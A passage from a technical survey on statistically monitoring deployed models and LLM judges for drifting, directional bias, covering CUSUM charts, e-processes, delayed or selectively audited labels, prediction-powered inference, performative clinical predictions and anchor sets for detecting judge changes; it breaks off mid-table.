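Most of the 2026 work on language models applies these methods within a single answer or conversation, treating each word or reasoning step as a case. It tests whether that output has gone wrong, not whether the model's judgments have drifted over months. Xie argues for guarantees that hold through repeated use of a deployed model, and suggests that an alarm should suspend any earlier claim that the model's scores are calibrated, but offers no experiments.

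Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether e-processes justify their added complexity over simpler monitors. A second model scored each step of an output for safety or correctness. The simple monitors raised an alarm when one score fell below a fixed threshold, which the researchers had set using labelled examples to limit false alarms. The other monitors combined all the scores so far into an e-process.

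On mathematics problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B, the e-processes caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did, but much later. The thresholds flagged errors about halfway through. The version of the e-process with an anytime guarantee also exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings, probably because it had to estimate its likelihood ratios from a limited set of examples, which made its bets only approximately fair. The betting game for signed errors does not have this weakness, because its fairness depends only on the mean.

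The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while monitors using Mistral's own word probabilities caught about half. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, every monitor caught fewer than 80% of the successful attempts. These results do not count against e-processes for long-term monitoring, because a solution has only a few steps and a known end. There is little repeated checking to protect against, and one very bad score is often the only evidence.

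*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM chart to the words of an answer, using a statistic learned from examples, to find where a model starts making things up. It measures ARL0 in tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, and treats 100 as the standard setting. At that setting, the false-alarm rate is 1% per token, or about one false alarm per paragraph.

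*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) is closer to the operator's problem because it follows a whole stream of cases. A model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the method must keep the error rate among those answers below a limit at all times. It tests each candidate threshold with a separate e-process and uses only thresholds that have passed. The experiments covered eight specialist benchmarks and four base models, with some streams deliberately arranged in unfavourable orders. Of the ten methods compared, only this one kept to the limit in every setting while still answering some cases.

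All of these monitors rely on outcomes or labels, which are often scarce in a stream of cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) fills in missing labels with predicted ones. It keeps an anytime-valid lower bound on a model's average risk since deployment and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original risk by more than a set tolerance. Because the bound is on an average since deployment, a long good record dilutes a recent fault here too.

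## How can bias be measured when true answers are scarce, late or selected?

In the running example, an expert rates ten randomly picked cases a day and finishes the same evening. In practice, references often arrive weeks later or exist only for cases that somebody had a reason to check. Either problem can hide a bias that would otherwise show up on a chart within days.

### Where references come from

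| Reference | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, such as a patient's return to hospital | As long as the event takes, often weeks or months | Each outcome is only 0 or 1, so sigma is large, and the judgment may have changed it |
| Expert audit | Hours to weeks | Experts cost money and disagree with one another |
| Automatic check, such as a test suite for code | Seconds to minutes | It covers only what its author thought to test |
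| Rating by a stronger model | Seconds | The stronger model may have a directional bias of its own |

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes human annotation as costly and slow, and adds that disagreement between annotators limits reproducibility when evaluation has to run continuously. A stronger model could replace the annotators, but its rate of agreement with humans doesn't show whether its judgments lean in one direction. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no question, 80% agreement is compatible with any directional bias from −0.20 to +0.20, depending on how the disagreements split.

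*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge by how often it flags failures and how often it wrongly flags successes. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks and correctly predicts 90% success. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes, the measured failure rate is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1, or 18%, and the agent looks overconfident by 8 percentage points even though it is calibrated. If the true failure rate doubles to 20%, the measured rate rises to 26%, so a 10-point increase appears as an 8-point increase.

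*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that correcting for this requires human labels. It also warns that a correction may work better for one model than for another, so an operator who replaces the monitored model should check the correction again.

### What a late reference costs

If every reference arrives 30 days after the judgment, the chart on any given day contains exactly what a chart without delay would have contained 30 days earlier, so each alarm comes 30 days late. The false-alarm rate doesn't change, and no choice of threshold removes the delay.

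The next table applies this to the fall of 0.10, with one sum and a false alarm every 100 days on average. The last column shows how much is missing from the summed risk scores by the time of the alarm.

| Reference | Lag | Time to gather evidence | Total delay | Missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating of 10 cases a day, same day | 0 | 3 days | 3 days | 31 |
| Expert rating of 10 cases a day, a week later | 7 days | 3 days | 10 days | 101 |
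| Yes-or-no outcome of 10 cases a day, 30 days later | 30 days | 11 days | 41 days | 411 |
| Yes-or-no outcome of all 100 cases a day, 30 days later | 30 days | 2 days | 32 days | 322 |

Checking ten times as many outcomes saves nine days, but a few quick expert ratings would help far more. Because of the lag, outcomes that arrive in the first 30 days after a repair still belong to judgments made before it, so the operator should record each outcome under the date of its judgment.

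Bias estimates can also be wrong when some outcomes are known sooner than others. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, and the 20 returns are spread evenly over the month. After three days, two patients have returned, and the other 98 outcomes are unknown because those patients could still return. An operator who averages only the known outcomes gets a signed error of 0.20 − 1 = −0.80 and wrongly concludes that the model greatly underestimates the risk.

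The safe remedy is to wait the full 30 days for everyone. A faster one is to compare the returns so far with the number expected by that day, which here is also two. That gives some evidence within days, but the operator has to know how returns are normally spread over the month, and a change in their timing would look like bias.

### Audits that leave out the worst errors

The operator already sends every case scored 0.50 or above to a human reviewer. Using these reviewers' ratings as references in place of the random audit is a mistake, and a hard one to notice. It's a natural mistake to make because the ratings cost nothing extra.

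A case is more likely to reach 0.50 if its error is positive, so the reviewed cases contain too many overestimates. With the earlier mix of dangerous and harmless cases, the mean signed error among reviewed cases is +0.097 even when the model is unbiased. After the true mean error falls to −0.10, the mean among reviewed cases is still +0.027. An operator who compares this with zero will conclude that the model slightly overrates risk. But nearly twice as many dangerous cases as before now score below 0.50, and none of them enters the audit.

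An operator who knew that the normal figure was +0.097 would at least see a fall of 0.07, but some other failures cause no such fall. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous cases are of a new kind, which the model scores around 0.20 instead of 0.70. About 93% of these fall below the threshold and are never reviewed. The mean among reviewed cases moves from +0.097 to +0.099, so this severe under-rating makes the model look, if anything, slightly more cautious.

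Medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests, because a patient's test result affects whether doctors order the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. This problem is usually called verification bias (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

The remedy is to audit every band of scores at a known rate and to weight each error by one over its case's chance of being audited. The operator may still want most audits among high scores. Say the expert rates eight cases a day from those scored 0.50 or above and two from the rest. Before the shift each band holds about 50 cases, so the chances are 16% and 4%, and the weights are 6.25 and 25. Each audited low-scored case stands for 25 cases. Adding up the weighted errors and dividing by the day's 100 cases gives the estimate in the last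 row:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases scored 0.50 or above, per day | 50 | 38 |
| Mean error among them | +0.097 | +0.027 |
| Mean error among the other cases | −0.097 | −0.178 |
| Eight high and two low audits, plain average | +0.058 | −0.014 |
| Eight high and two low audits, weighted | 0 | −0.100 |

The plain average of the ten audits is wrong both times, and after the shift it is so close to zero that a reader could wrongly conclude there is no bias.

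Large weights add noise, because one unusual error can then dominate the day. The next table shows the cost for an unbiased model:

| Ten audits a day | Standard deviation of the day's estimate | Equivalent number of random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 0.063 | 10 |
| Five high, five low | 0.055 | 13 |
| Eight high, two low | 0.069 | 8 |
| Nine high, one low | 0.092 | 5 |
| Ten high, none low | No valid estimate | – |

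Splitting the audits evenly between the bands gives a more precise estimate than picking cases at random, because it removes the chance of drawing too many cases from one band. Auditing eight high scores and two low ones loses the equivalent of about two audits a day, which is a reasonable trade for watching the high scores closely. Auditing nine and one loses the equivalent of half the audits. The single low audit then stands for 50 cases, so one error of −0.40 moves the day's estimate by −0.20.

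To use a CUSUM chart, the operator enters each day's weighted average as one observation and replaces sigma with the standard deviation of that average. Every band needs some audits, because weighting cannot make up for a band with none. The standard formulas also assume that audit rates are fixed in advance, so they need adjusting if the operator starts auditing more cases of whichever kind looked bad last week. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most related methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label.

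### Judgments that change the outcome

Random audits don't help when the judgment changes the answer. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of a complication if they go untreated, and is right. A preventive drug halves the risk. If doctors treat half of the group, 45% of the patients have the complication, and the mean signed error is +0.15. If the doctors come to trust the model and treat nine patients in ten, only 33% have it, and the error rises to +0.27, although the model and the patients haven't changed. If an operator responded by lowering the scores, fewer people who need the drug would get it.

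A prediction can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model has already classified as high-risk. An inflated score would then bring a patient's actual risk of readmission closer to the score.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, studied how to monitor models whose predictions alter what they predict, an effect called performativity. Their main example is TREWS, a warning system that estimates a hospital patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors who see a high score are more likely to give antibiotics, and how much they rely on the system depends on their past experience with it.

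Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but it can cause false alarms. These patients mostly have low scores, and the mix changes whenever doctors change whom they treat. Because some patients are harder to classify than others, the overall error rate depends on that mix. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues kept the patients and the model the same but made treatment follow the predictions much more closely from the 200th patient on. A CUSUM chart of the misclassification rate among untreated patients gave far too many false alarms.

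Their solution is to compare like with like. Instead of an overall error rate, the monitor tests whether untreated patients *with a given predicted risk* still have the event as often as before. They proved that this works under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This holds if doctors decide from the prediction alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the monitor can compare patients who match on those too.
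- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting gap stays the same. Say that patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have a risk of 30%, but the untreated ones among them have a risk of only 22%. If the true risk rises to 40% and the untreated risk to 32%, the monitor still measures the correct rise of 10 points.

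Neither assumption requires the operator to know how likely each patient was to receive treatment. This is an advantage over weighting, because when doctors follow a model closely, they treat almost every high-risk patient, and the few left untreated would need very large weights. However, the operator cannot confirm either assumption from the monitoring data, which don't show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

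Feng and colleagues also built a chart for this setting, the score-based CUSUM. "Score" is a statistical term here for the slope of the log-likelihood, and has nothing to do with the model's risk score. The procedure is as follows:

1. Use an initial set of untreated patients, from a period assumed to be free of drift, to estimate how often the event happens at each predicted risk.
2. For each new untreated patient, subtract the estimated probability from the outcome (1 or 0), and multiply the result by each quantity of interest, such as a constant and the predicted risk. Update the estimate only afterwards, so that no patient influences their own comparison.
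3. Add up these products from every possible starting point to the present, and take the largest total, ignoring its sign.
4. Simulate many histories in which the same patients have outcomes with no drift, and raise an alarm if the real total is higher than the simulations allow.

These steps describe the version that looks for a change in log-odds. The product with the constant is a signed error with its sign reversed, measured from a baseline that allows for known miscalibration. The simulated limits replace the fixed threshold h and adapt when the mix of untreated patients changes. They limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed monitoring period, but the actual false-alarm rate was above the target when the initial set was small.

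In simulations with a 10% limit, the chart detected drift more often than the other methods when doctors had low or medium trust in the model. With high trust, it did about as well as a much slower Bayesian method. A chart that weighted patients by their chance of going untreated never detected the drift at high trust, even though it used the true chances.

High trust delayed detection when the drift was worst among high-risk patients, because few of them went untreated. It made little difference when low-risk patients were affected too. In an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) suggest that an operator who expects problems among the patients most likely to be treated may need to do more than watch the untreated ones. For example, the operator could withhold the model's recommendation for some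 randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical. They also tested what happens when the second assumption fails. In the worst case, doctors began relying on an unrecorded risk factor just as the drift began, and the chart's power to detect the drift dropped by 30%.

Feng and colleagues ran their real-data test on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained it on patients from January 2018 to May 2019, froze it, and simulated monitoring from December 2019 with a 20% limit on false alarms. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its rise suggested a change around May. A real drift is plausible because the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery. But the test produced only one alarm on one dataset, and the researchers had to assume conditional exchangeability.

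The readmission study by Feng and colleagues compared several charts in twelve simulated settings. A chart that ignored treatment detected drift fastest when the drift affected every patient, but was among the slowest in some other settings. It was fast partly because treatment had already made the model look worse before any drift began. Randomising treatment with known probabilities made weighting valid, but it sped up detection only when the drift affected the treatment that doctors seldom chose.

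All of this work assumes that outcomes are available immediately. The 2022 paper leaves reporting delays to future research, so an operator whose outcomes arrive after 30 days has to add 30 days to any detection delay in these simulations.

### Predicting the missing references

When expert ratings are scarce but cheap ratings are plentiful, an operator can combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. Applied to signed errors, it works as follows. A cheap rater, such as a stronger model, rates every case. Subtracting its rating from the monitored model's judgment gives a predicted error. The estimate of the bias is then

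mean predicted error over unaudited cases + mean of (true error − predicted error) over audited cases

Suppose the predicted errors of the day's 90 unaudited cases average −0.02. In the ten audited cases, the true errors average −0.12 and the predicted errors average −0.03. The second term is then −0.12 − (−0.03) = −0.09, and the estimate is −0.02 + (−0.09) = −0.11.

The second term removes any directional bias in the cheap rater. If the rater is too generous by 0.15, the predicted errors are 0.15 too low, but the correction is 0.15 higher. The estimate is right on average however bad the rater is, as long as the audited cases are a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the rater must not be trained on the same data that the operator uses for the correction. A rater trained on the day's audits would look more accurate on them than it really is.

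A bad rater does, however, make the estimate noisier. With n audited and N unaudited cases, the variance is

variance of predicted errors / N + variance of (true error − predicted error) / n

Since n is small, the second part usually matters most. The difference inside its brackets is the cheap rating minus the expert's. When unaudited cases are plentiful, the method therefore helps only if the cheap rater differs less from the expert than the monitored model does.

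*PPI++* (2023) limits the damage by multiplying every predicted error by a constant between 0, which ignores the predictions, and 1, which uses them fully. The best constant depends on how strongly the predicted errors correlate with the true ones. For ten audited and 90 unaudited cases, and predicted errors that vary as much as the true ones, the daily estimate is as precise as one from this many random audits:

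| Correlation of predicted and true errors | Predictions used fully | Predictions used with the best constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 37 |

Giving full weight to a useless predictor wastes half of the audits. The best constant for such a predictor is zero, which avoids the waste, but in practice the operator has to estimate the constant, so a little waste remains. The benefit of a cheap rater depends on the correlation between predicted and true errors, which can be low even if the rater agrees well with experts. For example, a rater that repeats the monitored model's mistakes gives predicted errors near zero where the true errors are large, so a model closely related to the monitored one is a poor choice of rater.

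The method can also be combined with the audit by score band. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes the software library GLIDE, lists versions of the method that tune the constant separately in each band and versions that audit uncertain cases more often.

### Monitoring with predicted references

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, from February 2026, turns the estimate into the anytime-valid monitor described earlier. Its limit on false alarms holds even if the predicted labels are inaccurate. The proof requires at least one true label at every step, and the constant must depend only on earlier data.

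The paper tests the method on image classification, question answering by a language model and decoding radio signals. In the first two tasks, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the limit on false alarms was 25%, which is loose. The table gives approximate average alarm times, in steps:

| Task | Average risk passes the tolerated level | Alarm, with predicted labels | Alarm, true labels only |
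|---|---|---|---|
| Images, labels predicted by a larger model | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Questions for a language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

Predicted labels cut the delay by a fifth in the first task and by about an eighth in the second, a modest gain from 15 extra cases per step. A monitor that used no true labels failed to raise an alarm during the image experiment. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes another weakness of label-free detection, which can flag a possible change but cannot measure its size.

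Better predictors helped more. On the question task, the alarm came at step 509 with labels from a small open model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. When the method used the small model's labels fully, without tuning the constant, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone. This is partly because adding and subtracting predictions widens the range of possible values, which the anytime-valid bound has to allow for. A weak predictor may not reduce the noise enough to make up for this.

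These experiments monitored average loss, which does not show whether judgments are too high or too low. The method requires only that the monitored quantity be bounded, so an operator could rescale signed errors to lie between 0 and 1 and run a separate monitor for each direction.

The larger problem is that the average since launch responds slowly to recent changes. GLIDE's software tutorial, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, simulates an assistant that makes things up in 28% of conversations. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The model overestimates the rate by 10 percentage points, and the alarm is meant to sound when the rate exceeds 30%. In one simulation, the true rate began to climb after week 16 and passed 30% in week 18. The alarm sounded in week 38, when the weekly rate was about 55% but the average since launch was 36%.

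An operator can avoid that delay by computing the prediction-powered estimate daily. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.7 and the best constant, the standard deviation of the daily estimate drops from 0.063 to 0.047. Using these estimates in a CUSUM chart would cut the time to detect the fall of 0.10 from about three days to about two, with the same ten expert ratings a day.

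## Did the model change, or the grader, or the cases?

An alarm shows that the mean signed error has moved, but the model may not be the cause. If the cases fall into groups, then

mean signed error = sum over groups of: share of cases × (mean judgment − mean reference)

Any of the three quantities on the right can change. The model may start to judge the same cases differently, the grader that supplies the references may start to rate those cases differently, or the shares may shift while the model and the grader stay the same.

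Suppose the operator in the running example replaces the expert with a judge (a language model used as a grader). A new version of the judge then rates every case 0.10 higher. The mean signed error falls from 0 to −0.10, as it would if the model had begun to under-rate risk, and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after the same 29 cases on average. If the operator responds by adding 0.10 to the model's scores, a model that was right will over-rate every case.

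### How anchors reveal a changed grader

An anchor set is a fixed collection of cases with frozen human labels, and the current grader rescores the cases at intervals. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li used one to tell a change in the grader from a change in the model being graded. Li's grader is a judge that scores a deployed assistant's answers while a team watches for a fall in the scores, which could mean worse answers or a stricter judge. The judge's scores are also judgments, so comparing them with the human labels on the anchor set monitors the judge for directional bias.

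The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator has the judge score every anchor. The judge's mean signed error on the anchors is the baseline.
2. After every fifth live case, say, the operator draws one anchor at random and has the current judge score it.
3. One set of e-processes, the betting tests described earlier, looks for a rise or fall in the judge's signed errors on the anchors.
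4. A separate set looks for a fall in the scores of live cases.

The verdict depends on which alarms occur and when, using a "guard window" of W cases. The verdict is that the judge has changed if the anchors trigger an alarm before the live scores do, within W cases afterwards, or without any alarm from the live scores. The verdict is that the system has changed if the live scores trigger an alarm and the anchors don't trigger one in the next W cases.

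The anchor items and their labels are fixed and include none of the assistant's new answers, so only a change in the judge can alter the anchor scores. The chance of wrongly blaming the judge therefore stays below the limit set for the anchors, which was 10% in Li's experiments, however badly the assistant deteriorates. There is no such guarantee against wrongly blaming the assistant. A stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and if these trigger an alarm long before the anchors do, the rule attributes the drop to the assistant.

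### How well the anchors worked

Li simulated streams of 1,200 live cases from two collections with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. The change came after 300 cases, and each condition had 60 runs.

The first test used a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the assistant answers, the new judge was more lenient by up to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its scores for correctness hardly moved. The table shows how often the anchors caught the change:

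| Anchors | Live cases per anchor re-scored | Caught, assistant answers | Caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The set size and the re-scoring rate rose together, so these results don't show how much each contributed. The rate probably mattered more. In the 900 cases after the change, the judge re-scored an anchor 180 times at the highest rate but only 45 times at the lowest, and 45 re-scorings provide little evidence of such a small shift. Even at the highest rate, the median delay on the assistant answers was about 500 live cases.

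This tested detection more than attribution. The live monitor checked only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge, which would raise scores, could not have caused a false alarm about the assistant.

A stricter prompt gave the attribution rule a harder test. Li told the same Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 for answers and 0.23 for summaries. The table gives the number of runs in which the rule wrongly blamed the assistant:

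| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 cases | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 cases | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. It did better on summaries because the larger shift set off the anchors sooner. The only drawback of a wide window is a later verdict when the assistant is the cause.

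Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict even in the half of these runs where the assistant had also got worse, because a changed judge's scores are not reliable evidence about the assistant. An operator who gets this verdict still has to check the assistant once the judge is back to normal.

With too few anchors, the rule usually identified the wrong cause. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors with a window of 50, re-scoring one anchor per 20 live cases. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 98 of 120 runs on answers and 112 of 120 on summaries. With 200 anchors and one re-scored per five live cases, these errors fell to 0 and 6.

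Improving the live monitor can make it more common to blame the assistant wrongly. In the strict-prompt test on answers, the share of runs wrongly blamed on the assistant rose from 3% to 33% as the strong judge graded more of the live monitor's cases, because the live monitor raised alarms sooner but the anchors did not. An operator who pays for more live grading should therefore pay for more anchor scoring too. In Li's main setup, the whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every live case, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

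Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test, which compares the latest scores with the baseline after every new score, gave a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of answers. A Page-Hinkley test, with its threshold calibrated on 60 other unchanged streams, gave false alarms on only 8%, but it caught the lenient version change just 8% of the time and the stricter prompt 65% of the time. The e-processes caught both changes 97% of the time, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. (The figure is 97% and not 60 of 60 apparently because this comparison leaves out two runs in which the anchors had raised an alarm before the change.)

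The Page-Hinkley test used one threshold for all five qualities in both directions, and that threshold has to be high enough for the noisiest of them. I would therefore not judge CUSUM-type charts in general by this result. On summaries, the test caught the lenient change 40% of the time and the stricter prompt every time.

The streams were simulated from stored scores, with one change at a known place, and all the judges were Gemini models. An unchanged judge always returned the same score for the same anchor. Live judges often don't, so an operator would need to have them score the anchors several times to get a steady baseline. The anchors were pooled across topics, so a judge that had changed only on, say, programming questions would be harder to catch.

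The method also assumes that the human labels remain right. If an organisation changes its idea of a good answer, and changes the judge to match, the judge will disagree with the anchors' labels because those labels are out of date. Li suggests relabelling the anchors periodically.

### What a new judge or a new prompt can change

If newer judges were always stricter, an operator could plan for the change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether they are, using three pairs of open-weight judges from the same families and a frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals. They measured shifts in units of the standard deviation (SD) of the judges' scores.

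| Change of judge | Shift on 48 anchors | Shift on the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter, within chance |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient |

The main problem with the new version of Mistral is that it gave 93% of the pool the same score, which the average doesn't show. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem.

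Zhang and Yang therefore propose checking the new judge with about 200 calls before it grades anything that matters. The operator first tests whether the judge still tells good anchors from bad ones, and rejects it if it can't. The operator then compares how the old and new judges order the anchors. If the order differs by more than it does when the same judge scores the anchors twice, the operator should re-score the old cases or keep the old judge. Recalibrating is enough only if the overall level of the scores has moved but the order has not. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two further pairs of judges. For the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check's result was to recalibrate, and a larger run confirmed that the new judge was stricter.

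The anchors were less reliable for estimating the *size* of a shift. They overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's, which was 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the pool. Differences in proposal quality may explain this. Gemma's new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, so its average shift depends on how many of each the set contains. An operator who wants to subtract a judge's shift from the signed errors needs anchors that resemble the live cases.

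A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight judges evaluate the same answers in four collections, mostly by choosing the better of two. Going from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on one collection from 46% to 62%. But between successive MiniMax releases, accuracy never differed by more than about two points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

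The same study shows that effects of the software around a judge can be mistaken for effects of the judge itself. In a side experiment, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But whenever the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. It kept no log of how often this happened, so the study could not determine how much of the gain came from the debate. If unreadable replies become more common and the software turns each into a fixed score, the mean signed error will move while both models stay the same.

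Editing a prompt can have a larger effect than changing the model version. Zhu (2026), in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, had ChatGPT grade the same saved Gemini outputs with three versions of a grading prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. This is an extreme case, because there were only eight outputs and the first prompt failed all of them on structure. Still, Zhu sensibly recommends keeping the prompt and judge versions fixed and never pooling scores across versions.

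A prompt edit can also help on some cases and hurt on others. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at the US retailer Target that uses OpenAI's o3 to score how well recommended products fit. They edited the prompt partly to make o3's replies easier for software to read. After the edit, o3 wrongly flagged 10% of good recommendations for related items, down from 16%. But it also caught fewer of the bad recommendations for substitutes, 32% instead of 63% (the test contained only about 20 of these bad recommendations). The monitor records which judge produced each set of scores and checks each type of recommendation separately. Nesen and colleagues designed it to run alongside periodic re-scoring of a fixed set, but have not yet measured its detection delay or false alerts.

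### How a new mix of cases moves the mean

A rater that avoids the ends of a scale, a bias called central tendency, scores low cases too high and high cases too low, so its mean signed error depends on how many of each arrive. GPT-5 showed this pattern in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. It scored clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Of 97 drawings with a true score of 0, it gave 57 a score of 1. Of 100 drawings with a true score of 5, it gave 60 a score of 4 and only 22 a score of 5.

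If its few larger errors were two levels each, the mean signed error was about +0.7 for the worst drawings and −1.0 for the best. Now imagine a clinic that sees only these two groups, and suppose that a nearby memory clinic starts sending its patients there:

| | Mean signed error | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score 0 | +0.7 | 20% | 60% |
| True score 5 | −1.0 | 80% | 40% |
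| All drawings | | −0.66 | +0.02 |

The mean signed error over all drawings, in the last row, moves by more than two thirds of a level, although GPT-5 treats every drawing exactly as before. The new mean is nearly zero, so an operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the bias had gone away.

The change in the mean splits into two parts:

change in mean = sum of (new share × change in the group's mean error) + sum of (change in share × the group's old mean error)

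The first part shows whether the errors within groups have changed, and the second shows the effect of the change in the mix of cases. Here the first part is zero, and the second is 0.4 × 0.7 + (−0.4) × (−1.0) = 0.68, which is the whole change.

The simplest remedy is to stratify by computing the mean error separately for each group. In the example, neither group's mean changes, so neither would raise an alarm. To keep a single chart, the operator can instead reweight the audited errors by multiplying each one by its group's old share divided by its new share. The weights are 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, for the worst drawings and 0.80/0.40, or 2, for the best. The reweighted mean is then 0.6 × 0.33 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 2 × (−1.0) = −0.66, the same as before.

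Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the noise is equal in both groups, ten audits with these weights give only as much precision as six ordinary ones. The operator can avoid this loss by picking two drawings from the first group and eight from the second, if the groups are known before the audit.

In practice that rules out grouping by true score, which nobody knows until the expert has rated the case. Grouping by the model's score is worse, because if the model drifts, cases move between groups and part of the drift looks like a change in the mix of cases. The groups should be based on something neither the model nor the grader determines, such as the referring clinic, the customer or the type of task. The errors also need to differ between groups, or reweighting will change nothing.

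The plain average is still useful because it shows how far off today's scores are as a whole, which matters to anyone who adds them up. The reweighted average shows whether the errors on similar cases have changed.

Nesen and colleagues' figures from Target show how much the mix of cases can affect the overall flag rate in a live system. In one run, o3 flagged 33% of 1,065 related items, 13% of 461 substitutes and 39% of bundles, or 28% overall. If the counts of related items and substitutes had been swapped, the overall rate would have been 22%, with no change in the judge or in the quality of any type of recommendation.

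Better prompts may reduce central tendency, but they did not remove it in the clock study. Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt raised GPT-5's share of correct scores from 22% to 52% for the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% for the worst. Removing the medical language, which might have been making the model cautious, reduced overall accuracy.

### When opposite biases cancel

As noted earlier, opposite biases in different groups can cancel even if the mix never changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PsychAgent*, had Gemini 3 and two graduate students with psychology-related training rate 522 counselling dialogues from three AI systems. Each dialogue got four ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows Gemini's mean signed error, with each student in turn as the reference:

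| Counselling system | Student A as reference | Student B as reference |
|---|---|---|
| PsychAgent | +0.009 | −0.066 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.096 | +0.014 |
| TheraMind | −0.170 | −0.076 |
| All three | −0.022 | −0.043 |

Compared with Student A, Gemini scored Qwen3-Max too high and TheraMind too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so Gemini looks almost unbiased overall. Gemini put the two systems 0.47 points apart, compared with 0.20 for Student A. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each system's figure is 0.02 to 0.04, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

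The choice of reference explains some of the bias, however. When Student B is the reference, the bias on Qwen3-Max almost disappears and the bias on TheraMind shrinks by more than half. If Student B had replaced Student A partway through monitoring, Gemini's mean error on TheraMind would have risen by about 0.09 with no change in Gemini. Human graders need anchors too, and the operator can mix old cases into their work without labeling them as old.

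When groups of cases have opposite biases, the overall mean also depends on the mix of groups. If all the dialogues had come from TheraMind, Gemini's mean error against Student A would have been −0.170 instead of −0.022. Separate charts for the main groups would show each bias regardless of the mix.

### What to check after an alarm

The three causes have different effects, which an operator can look for using two fixed sets of cases. The grader scores the anchor set again, and the monitored model judges a set of past inputs again to compare with its original judgments.

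| | Model changed | Grader changed | Mix changed |
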